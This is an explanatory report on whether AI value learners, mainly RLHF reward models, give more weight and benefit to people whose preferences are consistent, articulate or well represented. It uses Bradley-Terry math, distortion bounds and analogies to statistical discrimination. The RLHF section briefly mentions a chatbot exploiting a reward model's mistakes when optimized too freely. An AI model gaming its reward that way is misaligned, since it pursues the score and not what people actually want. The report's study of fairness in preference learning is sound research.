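# Do AI systems that learn human values favor the people whose preferences are easiest to read?

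## What it means to read a preference and to favor a person

Value learning is the area of AI research that studies systems which infer what people want and act on those inferences. A programmer can write down the goal of chess in a few lines of code, but nobody has managed to do the same for a kind reply or a fair summary, so a *value learner* relies on evidence from people's choices, ratings and words. That evidence is uneven. Some people state their wishes plainly and repeat them the same way a week later, while others hesitate or change their minds, and many never appear in the data. Whether value learners favor the people who are easy to read is partly a question about statistics, but it also depends heavily on what "favor" means.

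Researchers use the term in narrower and wider senses. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to recovering explicit values from human demonstrations. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as starting from observed behavior and inferring the goal that would explain it. Other systems start from side-by-side comparisons, numerical scores, corrections or plain language. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues count all of these as usable feedback in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023). In every case, the learner treats what a person did as evidence of what the person wants.

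### From one choice to a trained system

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot why her bread did not rise and gets two answers. One explains in two lines that the yeast was probably dead and suggests trying a fresh packet. The other is a full page on yeast, flour and kitchen temperature. Ana clicks on the short one.

Developers ask people to choose the better answer rather than write the ideal one because judging is easier than writing. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as one of the core reasons the method works. Annotators can also give a thumbs up, a score from 1 to 5, or a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early chatbot projects used an eight-point scale of that kind but, Lambert reports, reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. This discarded what annotators had recorded about *how much* better one answer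 was.

What happens next is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version. Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then have it produce several answers to the same question, and *annotators*, the people who rate or compare outputs for training, choose between them. The developers use those choices to train a *reward model*, often a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, or score. They adjust it until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point, because optimizing too freely for the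 score can lead the chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ana's click about bread can therefore affect an answer about pastry that a stranger gets months later.

Some comparisons have a right answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several chatbots. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa. The annotator preferred the second answer, and picking Zuma would have been a mistake. In many other comparisons, the choice may only reflect the annotator's taste, as when Lambert's *Lecture 8* presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. The reward model receives both kinds of judgment in the same format, as a winner and a loser. The model's single score also has to reflect tone, length, honesty, helpfulness and the annotator's taste.

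Human comparisons are one of several inputs used to train current systems. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks that hired workers perform, and says the later stages of training are meant to produce behavior that fits the values in a written constitution. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

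### The Bradley-Terry model

People click on the wrong thing, get tired and waver, so a learner needs some account of how wants turn into choices. The usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a person values option X more than option Y by an amount d, then

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d))

where exp is the exponential function and β is the person's *consistency*. Say Ana values the short answer one unit more than the long one, so that d = 1, and say her β is also 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. Ana picks the short answer 73 times in 100 and the long one the other 27, although she prefers the short one throughout.

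Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe β as a setting that runs from completely random choice at zero to always choosing the best option at infinity. A few values show how it works together with d:

| Consistency | Slight preference (d = 0.2) | Clear preference (d = 1) | Strong preference (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.5 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
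| β = 1 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 3 | 65% | 95% | over 99% |

At β = 0, the strength of the preference makes no difference. Every other row rises from left to right, which means people more often choose the option they value less when the options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) identifies this as the important thing the model gets right, but acknowledges that the model misses other features of human choice.

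The figure 73% appears twice in the table because the formula contains β and d only as a product. A person with a strong preference who chooses less consistently (β = 0.5, d = 2) picks the preferred answer exactly as often as a more consistent person with half the preference (β = 1, d = 1), so we can't tell them apart however many times they choose between those two answers. Asking about more pairs doesn't help either, since doubling all of a person's values and halving their β leaves every choice as likely as before. Developers commonly avoid the problem by assuming β = 1 for everybody. Barnett and colleagues let β differ between people, but they assume that each person's β is given to the learner in advance.

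A second ambiguity is where the randomness comes from. In the story about Ana, one person wavers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the same formula from annotators who each have a fixed personal slant and always answer accordingly. Their answers look random only because the learner cannot predict which annotator it will get. A split of 73 to 27 could come from one hesitant Ana or from a hundred people with firm and opposite opinions. A learner that pools everyone's judgments without tracking who gave them cannot distinguish the two cases.

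Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the model, which is that human errors are often systematic. People react to how a question is framed and feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so their choices depart from their interests in a consistent direction that no value of β can represent. A learner that expects only random errors will mistake these systematic ones for preferences.

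### Ways of being easy to read

A person is *articulate* if they say clearly what they want, in words or in some other form the learner can use. If Ana adds "two lines, please, and no chemistry", she tells the learner more than a dozen clicks would. Being articulate takes time and the right circumstances as well as skill. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from scientists' peer reviews. One reviewer, a senior professor with a light teaching load, writes 800 words per paper. Another, a postdoc who works sixty-hour weeks and reviews papers at midnight, writes 400. The difference in length reflects how much spare time they have, but a learner that uses only the text will treat it as a difference in care or expertise.

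A *consistent* person answers the same question the same way twice, which in the formula means a high β for any given strength of preference. If Ana has a clear preference and β = 1, her two answers match only about 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared). With β = 3, they match 91% of the time. A careful person can also be inconsistent because their tastes are still forming. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who tries one genre after another before settling on thrillers, so the early choices conflict.

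Barnett and colleagues found that the most consistent people are often not the most informative. If option A is worth slightly more than option B, a perfectly consistent teacher picks A every time, so the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much. A somewhat less consistent teacher sometimes picks B, and the frequency of those slips shows that the gap is small. The learner can therefore read the order of a steady person's preferences easily, but has more trouble reading their strength. This holds only if the learner already knows how prone to slips the teacher is. Otherwise, the learner faces the problem of the two 73% cells.

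A person is *well represented* when the data include many similar people. This depends more on the other people than on the person, and it matters because AI systems use what they learn about one person to understand the next. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes a method that first finds a small number of preference patterns in a whole population and then treats each new person as a mixture of them, so that very few comparisons are enough to estimate the person's mixture. This works only if the patterns include the ones needed to describe that person. A hesitant, inarticulate person with ten thousand close matches in the data may be quite easy to predict, while someone who clearly and consistently expresses an unusual preference may fit no mixture at all.

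### Accuracy, influence and benefit

Being favored can also mean several things. *Accuracy* is how closely the learner's estimate of a person's preferences matches their actual preferences. *Influence* is how much those actual preferences change the learner's decision, and *benefit* is how much better off the learner's actions make the person. "The system works well for her" can mean any of these.

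Suppose a cooking website has to choose one style for its assistant, short answers or long ones. Ana and Ben each value short answers one unit more than long ones. Carla values long answers 1.5 units more than short ones. The learner has questioned all three at length and has every figure right. It adds up the figures, gets 2 units for short answers and 1.5 for long ones, and makes the assistant brief. Carla gets the style she likes less, even though the learner read her preference as accurately as Ana's.

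Carla's influence is harder to state. She cut the margin from 2 units to 0.5, a larger shift than Ana or Ben produced, but she did not change the decision. If Ben had cared only 0.4 units, the decision would have gone Carla's way. A person can therefore have considerable weight in the calculation without changing a given decision.

Dev has never rated an answer, and the learner has no information about him, but he likes short answers and is delighted to get them. He is a *stakeholder*, someone whose interests the system affects whether or not they supplied data, and he benefits without any accuracy or influence. A paid annotator who compares bread answers all day and never visits the website has influence but no benefit. The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar distinction in "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", an article that *power and luck* (2012) discusses. Barry defines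 luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying increases that chance. By these definitions, Dev is lucky, and Carla was not decisive even though she tried.

### Why the answer is not obvious

Being articulate, consistent or well represented may increase how accurately a learner reads a person, how much influence that person has, or how much they benefit. Pairing each trait with each outcome gives nine possible links, and confirming one does not settle whether the others hold.

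One reason for doubt is that random errors might cancel. Some people who want short answers will click on the long one by mistake, and some who want long answers will do the reverse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* adds that a system that only has to pick the best answer needs to rank the options correctly but doesn't need exact probabilities. Political economists use the term "Miracle of Aggregation" for the same idea about elections, that ignorant voters can still produce good results if their mistakes balance out. *Majorities Against Utility* (Caplan 2008) reviewed a large body of evidence against this idea and concluded that voters' errors tend to go in the same direction and compound.

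Even where the miracle of aggregation works, it does not obviously treat people alike. Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson, in a 2002 passage quoted in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, argued that the more politically capable citizens have the dominant influence on the electorate as a whole. They based much of this argument on the claim that aggregation reduces noise. If wavering voters cancel one another out, the steady ones decide the outcome. That may improve the decision while leaving the wavering voters with very little say in it.

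The other reason is that weak preferences may deserve less weight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that when everybody always picks their favorite, a vote doesn't show whether a person cares a great deal or is breaking a tie. Noisy choices give some of that information. Someone who barely minds will split close to half and half, adding little to either side, while someone who minds a lot will choose the same side nearly every time. This helps a learner that aims for the highest average satisfaction. But a low β also produces a near-even split. Ben's clicks may look like coin flips because he doesn't care how long the answers are, in which case the learner is right to give them little weight. They would look the same if he cared a lot but was clicking through on his phone at the end of a night shift, and then the learner would be wrong to discount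 them.

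## How inconsistent choices lose weight when judgments are pooled

The standard reward model is a *pooled estimate*, meaning that developers combine everyone's judgments without recording who made each one and fit a single set of scores to them all. This procedure gives hesitant people less influence than steadier people who care just as much, even though nothing in it singles out the hesitant. The size of this gap follows from the Bradley-Terry formula.

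### What one person adds to the margin

For two options, X and Y, the learner sets the gap between their scores so that X's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. X therefore gets the higher score whenever it wins more than half the comparisons. The vote margin is the distance between X's share of wins and one half.

Write σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the Bradley-Terry curve. A person with consistency β who values X more than Y by d picks X with probability σ(β·d). Someone who flipped a coin would pick X half the time and leave the margin where it was. Before averaging over the pile, each judgment from this person therefore adds

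σ(β·d) − 1/2

to the margin. A person who never slips adds 1/2, which counts as one full vote.

| β·d | Picks the preferred option | Added to the margin | Share of a full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.12 | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.38 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 96% |

At β·d = 0.5, about 62 of a hundred judgments favor the preferred option and 38 go against it. The 38 cancel 38 of the 62, leaving a margin of 24 for the preferred option. Random errors do cancel, as the miracle of aggregation requires, but they mostly cancel the same person's considered choices.

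When β·d is small, a person's contribution is about β·d/4, so halving their consistency roughly halves their influence. The contribution grows more slowly as β·d increases. Raising β·d from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10, and no one counts for more than one full vote, however consistent or strong their preferences are.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved a general version for systems that answer many kinds of question. They assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of fixed features, that the training questions resemble the ones the system will face, and that each annotator supplies the same share of judgments on every kind of question. Under those conditions, a model trained on pooled judgments affects people's welfare exactly as a lottery would if it picked an annotator at random for each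 new question and gave the answer that person would have clicked, including any mistakes. A hesitant annotator is as likely to be picked as a steady one, but will often choose the answer they like less.

The same result gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that anyone can do better by answering as though their preferences were stronger than they are, and that exaggerating further always helps. Because β and d enter the formula only as a product, exaggerating a preference and acting on it more consistently are the same behavior. An annotator who understood pooling would always click on the answer they preferred, even when the two were nearly tied.

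### A majority that loses

In an invented example, 60% of the judgments come from people with β = 0.5 who prefer X by 1 unit, and the other 40% come from people with β = 2 who prefer Y by 1 unit. Everyone cares equally and X has more support, so X is the better choice for a learner that aims for the highest average satisfaction. It leads by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 units.

X's supporters pick X 62% of the time, and Y's supporters pick it by mistake 12% of the time. X's share of all wins is therefore

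0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.42

and the pooled estimate scores Y higher, by 0.32. Out of every hundred judgments, the 60 from X's supporters are worth about 15 net votes and the 40 from Y's supporters about 30. X's supporters would have to supply about 76% of the judgments to draw level. If their β were 0.1 instead of 0.5, they would need 94%.

Training can then make the chatbot produce the response with a modestly higher score almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats AI training as a kind of voting, gives a formula for the ideal case. Training multiplies the chatbot's odds of producing Y rather than X by exp(k × score gap), where k is how hard the developers push toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot starts out producing X and Y equally often. With a gap of 0.32, it produces Y 58% of the time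 at k = 1 and 96% of the time at k = 10. According to the survey, many developers also take a majority vote among annotators before fitting anything, which discards the size of the margin even earlier.

### The same clicks with another explanation

Now suppose that everyone has β = 1, but X's supporters prefer it by only 0.5 units while Y's supporters prefer theirs by 2. The products β·d are still 0.5 and 2, so every person makes every choice with the same probability as before and X again wins 42% of the comparisons. This time the pooled estimate is right to favor Y, because the average difference in value is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5.

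As with Ben's near-random clicks, a developer who sees only the data cannot tell which account is true. Here, whether X or Y is the better choice depends on the answer.

Economists who study discrete choice, such as whether a commuter takes the bus or the car, call this the problem of scale. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the economists' model for annotators. Each time a person looks at an answer, their impression of it is its real value to them plus random noise, and they pick the answer that makes the better impression. Let τ be the typical size of the noise. If the noise follows one common distribution, the chance of choosing X is σ(d/τ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1/τ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates the ambiguity with a pair that people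 label correctly 90% of the time. Either doubling the noise or halving every difference in value lowers that to 75%.

The usual assumption that β = 1 amounts to setting τ to 1, as Dong and colleagues do for simplicity. This is harmless for a single person, because it only fixes the unit in which the learner measures that person's values. Setting τ to 1 for everybody is a much stronger assumption, because it treats all people as equally noisy and attributes any remaining difference in how firmly they choose to how much they care. The pooled estimate implicitly relies on this assumption, which is the second account of the example.

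Other assumptions can separate the two, but they carry their own risks. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which annotators share one set of values but each has their own β. If Y were the better answer for everybody, this model could explain X's supporters only by giving them a negative β, which would mean that 60% of the judgments came from people who tend to pick the worse answer.

The ambiguity also affects research on real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's own choices in four collections of human judgments, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. They report that in the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction. But the strength they measured is the product of β and d, so the same pattern would appear if the participants all cared equally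 and some answered more carefully.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found almost no relationship, in two datasets, between how often annotators contradict themselves and their demographics or psychological traits. Inconsistency varied with the subject as well as with the person, so the hesitant are not a fixed set of people. Someone can have close to a full vote on cooking and a quarter of a vote on politics. The lower weight may reflect a strong but conflicted view, a careless click or no opinion at all.

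### Three or more options and the Borda count

When there are more than two options, a pooled estimate ranks them by *Borda count* rather than by majority, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other options.

Suppose the cooking website can offer a short answer, a long answer or a video, and its annotators always choose the option they prefer. Of these annotators, 60% rank the short answer first, then the long one, then the video. The other 40% rank the long answer first, then the video, then the short answer.

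| | Against short | Against long | Against video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Video | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer ranks first, although 60% of the annotators prefer the short one. If the website drops the video, which is nobody's first choice, the short answer ranks first.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The learner's scores fit the data best when every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Raising an option's score always raises its predicted wins, so an option that won more often must have the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

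We can use the theorem to work out which option gets the higher score, but the scores may still misdescribe the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of scores can reproduce all the pooled win rates, the learner finds the scores that fit best overall, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. If all three pairs in the example are equally common, the best-fitting scores put the long answer 0.31 above the short one. That gap implies that the long answer beats the short one 58% of the time, when it actually does so 40% of the time.

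Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another interpretation of Borda, in which each person effectively gives every option a percentile equal to the share of the alternatives they like less. The 40% rank the short answer last, below even the video, which counts as a stronger objection than ranking it second. An option's position in someone's ranking is thus a rough substitute for how much they care, but it depends on which other options are on the list.

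Inconsistent people have less influence here in the same way as before. Each slip pulls an option's win rate toward one half, so the person's percentiles bunch in the middle. Someone with β = 0 gives every option the same percentile and has no effect on the ranking.

The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited data, where the learner can give each option any score. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that this can lead a model to rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator prefers the same one.

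### What very consistent people conceal

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. For the poorer users, the information may decide whether they can afford to go. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the majority wins the comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, because the choices show which answer each user prefers but not how strongly.

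The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. It suggests that giving extreme preferences less weight can be reasonable, since a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

Gölz and colleagues use a ratio called *distortion* to measure how much the average person can lose. It is the highest average satisfaction a system could provide if its designers knew everyone's true values, divided by the average the trained system does provide, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while a distortion of 3 means some population would get only a third of what was possible.

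In their setup, each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and everybody has the same β. They call β the temperature, but it is what this report calls consistency. At β = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference chooses against it about once in 150 choices.

They found that distortion under RLHF grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β², if nothing limits how far training can move the chatbot. They compare RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. Its distortion is exactly (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)), or roughly β/2 when β is large. The upper limit they prove for RLHF is the square of the exact expression.

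| β | Nash learning | RLHF, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers penalize a chatbot for straying from its starting point. With this penalty, Nash learning keeps the same bound, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons. The scores of the other two then mostly reflect how each fares against the common answer, and can put them in the wrong order. If the chatbot almost never gave the common answer before this training, and the penalty keeps it from starting to, it has to choose between the other two based on these unreliable scores. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for some ways of selecting the pairs that annotators see.

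When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than Nash learning does. The proof uses a population in which every answer wins half its comparisons against every other, so the comparisons give no information about which answer is better. For example, let β = 5 and suppose one of many possible answers is special. For 4.8% of people, the special answer is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For the other 95.2%, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the rest is worth 0.02. Members of the small group each add 0.49 to the special answer's margin, which is close to the maximum. Members of the large group each subtract only 0.025, but there are twenty times as many of them, so the two effects cancel exactly.

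The special answer is worth 0.048 to the average person, 2.5 times as much as each of the others, which are worth 0.019. But the data are equivalent to fair coin flips, so adding a million more people wouldn't help a learner identify the special answer. The learner has to guess, and when there are many answers, it will nearly always guess wrong.

A learner could notice that a few people choose the special answer every time if each person answered more than once and the learner kept track of who said what. Gölz and colleagues show that several comparisons per person do not improve the worst case for RLHF or Nash learning, because both work from pooled win rates. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that a modest number of repeated questions to the same person about the same task is enough to rank options by average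 value, if the learner already knows β. Such data are scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot answers, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

The losses in the table rise with β because of the curve's shape. Near the middle, the curve is almost a straight line, so an option's win rate rises steadily with its average value, and adding up wins is close to adding up how much people care. A high β pushes preferences toward the ends, where the curve is almost flat. With β = 10, an option preferred by 0.5 wins 99.3% of the time and one preferred by 1 wins 99.995%, so caring twice as much adds less than one percentage point to the win rate. Some inconsistency therefore helps a learner, as long as everyone is equally inconsistent. The majority in the 60/40 example lost because its members were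 less consistent than their opponents.

These bounds assume a single β for everyone, so they do not cover that kind of inequality. Nash learning does not help with it either, because when there are only two options, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, which is Y in the 60/40 example.

Distortion is also a worst-case measure, and there is some evidence that losses are smaller in ordinary disagreements. Using four datasets, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how a system would do if it picked a participant at random for each question and followed that person's firm preference, which is equivalent to pooled RLHF when nobody answers by mistake. The system lost only a limited part of the best achievable total. They found few cases in which a small group with very strong preferences faced a large, nearly indifferent majority. This evidence is limited because they inferred the strength of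 each preference from choices, so a group that cared intensely but answered erratically would have looked indifferent.

A good average can also hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best possible guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups of users at once, not only for the whole population.

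## Why an impartial learner still serves well-understood people better

Suppose a learner keeps each person's answers separate instead of pooling them, has an accurate measure of how noisy they are, and counts a unit of benefit to each person equally. Its decisions will still tend to help easy-to-read people more, because of a sound statistical practice called *shrinkage*.

### Shrinkage

When a measurement is noisy, the best guess at the true value usually lies somewhere between the measurement and the group average. Where it lies depends on the *reliability* r, the share of the variation in what the learner observes that reflects real differences between people:

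best guess = r × signal + (1 − r) × average

Suppose the average visitor to the cooking website is indifferent between short and long answers, and two visitors' clicks both suggest a preference of 2 units for long ones. The learner's best guess is 1.8 units for the first visitor, whose clicks have a reliability of 0.9, but only 0.4 units for the second, whose clicks have a reliability of 0.2. The learner therefore treats the second visitor as nearly typical.

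Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried shrinkage on 18 baseball players, using each one's first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict the rest. Roberto Clemente had hit safely in 40% of his attempts, against an average of 26.5%. Shrinkage kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the average, which put Clemente at 29.0%. Across all 18 players, it cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5. It didn't help with Clemente, who hit 34.6% over the rest of the season, so his raw figure was 5.4 percentage points too high and his shrunken one was 5.6 points too low.

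The mathematical guarantee behind shrinkage covers only the total error. Shrinkage can make any particular estimate worse, as Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*. People who really are unusual bear most of that risk. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move. One such limit put the estimate for Clemente at 35.1%, very close to the true value, and still cut the total error by a factor of 3.

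Shrinkage pulls noisier measurements more strongly toward the average, which can change the ranking. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more infections than expected, and the runner-up had 21% more. But the first city's figure was nearly eight times as noisy. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above expected and the runner-up's to 19%, so the first city dropped to twelfth. It may still have had the worst outbreak, but its data were too noisy to show it.

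Systems that learn individual preferences work in a similar way. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user as a range of possible preferences, which narrows as the user supplies more comparisons. For users with little data, the system draws on patterns from the whole population, and training gives less weight to uncertain estimates. In the *Agentic-Priors* (2026) experiments, the learner's knowledge of the population mattered most at first, but each user's own choices gradually outweighed it.

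For some current data, the best amount of shrinkage may be close to total. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model into a part that all users share and a personal correction for each user. On PRISM and another large collection, Community Alignment, the corrections did not reliably improve predictions, even for Community Alignment users with at least 250 comparisons each. For new users, a correction based on five comparisons made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than assuming those users were typical.

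The method found individual preferences when the researchers planted them in the data, so it can detect at least some. It might still miss preferences that are weaker or take a different form, and Lee and colleagues do report gains from personalization on PRISM. But if Eldagla and colleagues are right, users of such a system benefit mainly from having tastes close to the average, and being consistent helps them little.

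### One decision for everybody

The following model is this report's own. A learner chooses between two options for a whole population, such as short or long answers for every visitor to a website. Person i gains d_i from the first option over the second, and d_i is negative if they prefer the second. Each d_i is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², so no group cares more than another on average. The learner sees d_i plus random noise of variance v_i. The reliability of that signal is

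r_i = τ² / (τ² + v_i)

The learner knows everyone's reliability and wants the highest expected total welfare. The result follows in a few steps:

1. The average gain is 0, so the learner's best guess at person i's gain is r_i times the signal.
2. It adds up these guesses and picks the first option if the sum is positive. With this information, no other rule gives a higher expected total.
3. Each guess has variance τ²·r_i, so the sum has a standard deviation of τ·√Σr, where Σr is everybody's reliability added together.
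4. The covariance between person i's true gain and the sum, which measures how closely they move together, is τ²·r_i. A person who is half as reliable therefore has half as strong a connection to the decision.
5. When the sum is positive, person i's average gain is this covariance divided by the standard deviation, times √(2/π). The learner picks the first option half the time, so we halve the result.

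Person i's expected benefit, compared with flipping a coin between the options, is therefore

τ·r_i / √(2π·Σr)

Everyone shares the same denominator, so benefit is proportional to reliability. Suppose there are 100 people, half with r = 0.8 and half with r = 0.4:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the learner's guess | 0.2τ² | 0.6τ² |
| Decisions that go the person's way | 53.3% | 51.6% |
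| Expected benefit over a coin flip | 0.041τ | 0.021τ |

The first half benefit twice as much as the second, although the learner weighs everyone's welfare equally and makes no reasoning mistakes. It responds less to the second half because their signals contain less information about what would help them. In this model, people with more reliable signals are understood more accurately, have more influence and benefit more.

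The easy-to-read people gain slightly from what the hard-to-read people lose. If the learner could read all 100 people perfectly, each would expect a benefit of 0.040τ, slightly less than the easy-to-read half get now. Better measurement would raise the total benefit. Giving every signal the same weight would equalize the benefits but lower the total.

The two-to-one ratio depends on the population being evenly divided on average. If people prefer the first option by an average of just 0.1τ, the learner usually picks it, most people's benefit comes from that shared preference, and the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1. The ratio is also smaller for a personal assistant that decides separately for each user. Nobody else's signals affect the decision, so the user's expected benefit is τ·√(r/2π), and someone with r = 0.8 gets 1.4 times as much as someone with r = 0.4.

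### Statistical discrimination

Economists studied a similar problem in hiring in the 1970s. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, describes an employer who dislikes no group but can judge applicants' skill only from an imperfect test. Most of the paper concerns employers who believe that groups differ in average skill or in how widely skill varies. In a final case, the test measures Black applicants' skill less reliably than white applicants', so the employer has reason to give less weight to a Black applicant's score.

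Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, use the same shrinkage formula for an employer's estimate of skill. A high scorer from the less reliably measured group gets a lower offer than someone with the same score from the other group. A low scorer from the less reliably measured group gets a higher offer, because shrinkage pulls low scores up. If both groups are equally skilled on average and employers pay everyone their estimated worth, average pay is equal because the two effects cancel.

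Aigner and Cain found that a gap in average pay appears if employers dislike risk or hire only people with high estimated skill. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, and employers hire only people they expect to be better than average. They hire half of the first group and nobody from the second, although both groups are equally skilled. This result depends on shrinkage. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that an employer who applies a high cutoff to raw scores would hire *more* people from the noisier group, because noise pushes more of them over the cutoff.

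A value learner uses its estimates to choose an action, so it is more like an employer who assigns workers to jobs than one who only sets their pay. In *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) studied employers who give each worker the task that seems to suit them best. They compared two equally skilled populations, one of which has test scores and résumés that reveal less about skill. That population earns no more than the other on average at any firm, and less at some. This follows from Blackwell's theorem, which shows that having more information never makes a decision-maker who uses it correctly do worse on average.

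The comparison with employment has important limits, because being hard to read can help a worker. Workers want a high estimate whether or not it is accurate, so an unskilled worker is better off if a noisy test hides their lack of skill. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that better information can also lower a whole group's average pay if employers overrate that group. In the model of one shared decision, by contrast, people lose by being hard to read whichever option they prefer and however strongly they prefer it.

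Workers in these models also don't compete to influence a single decision, so one worker's informative test score does not reduce another's pay. In the value-learning model, by contrast, easy-to-read people gain slightly from the others' noise.

Aigner and Cain doubted that unreliable tests explained much of the real pay gap. They expected large firms to absorb the risk, less cautious employers to bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and test makers to develop better tests for groups that existing ones measured badly. The first two remedies have no clear counterpart when a single learner makes one decision for everybody. Phelps took no position on how much real discrimination was statistical, but wrote that statistical discrimination was "no less damaging to its victims."

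*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) notes that estimates for a minority group can be noisier simply because the decision-maker has fewer past cases to learn from. Being poorly represented in the data can therefore lower a person's r, even when the noise doesn't come from the person being measured.

### When errors average out

The model so far treats people's preferences as unrelated. Suppose that n people all gain the same amount from the first option and the learner treats them as one group. It can then average their signals, which reduces the noise from v to v/n if each person's errors are random and independent. The group's reliability becomes τ² / (τ² + v/n).

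| People in each group | Group reliability if each r = 0.8 | Group reliability if each r = 0.4 | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 1.02 |

With fifty people in each group, the advantage of being easy to read nearly disappears. It remains substantial in groups of two or five.

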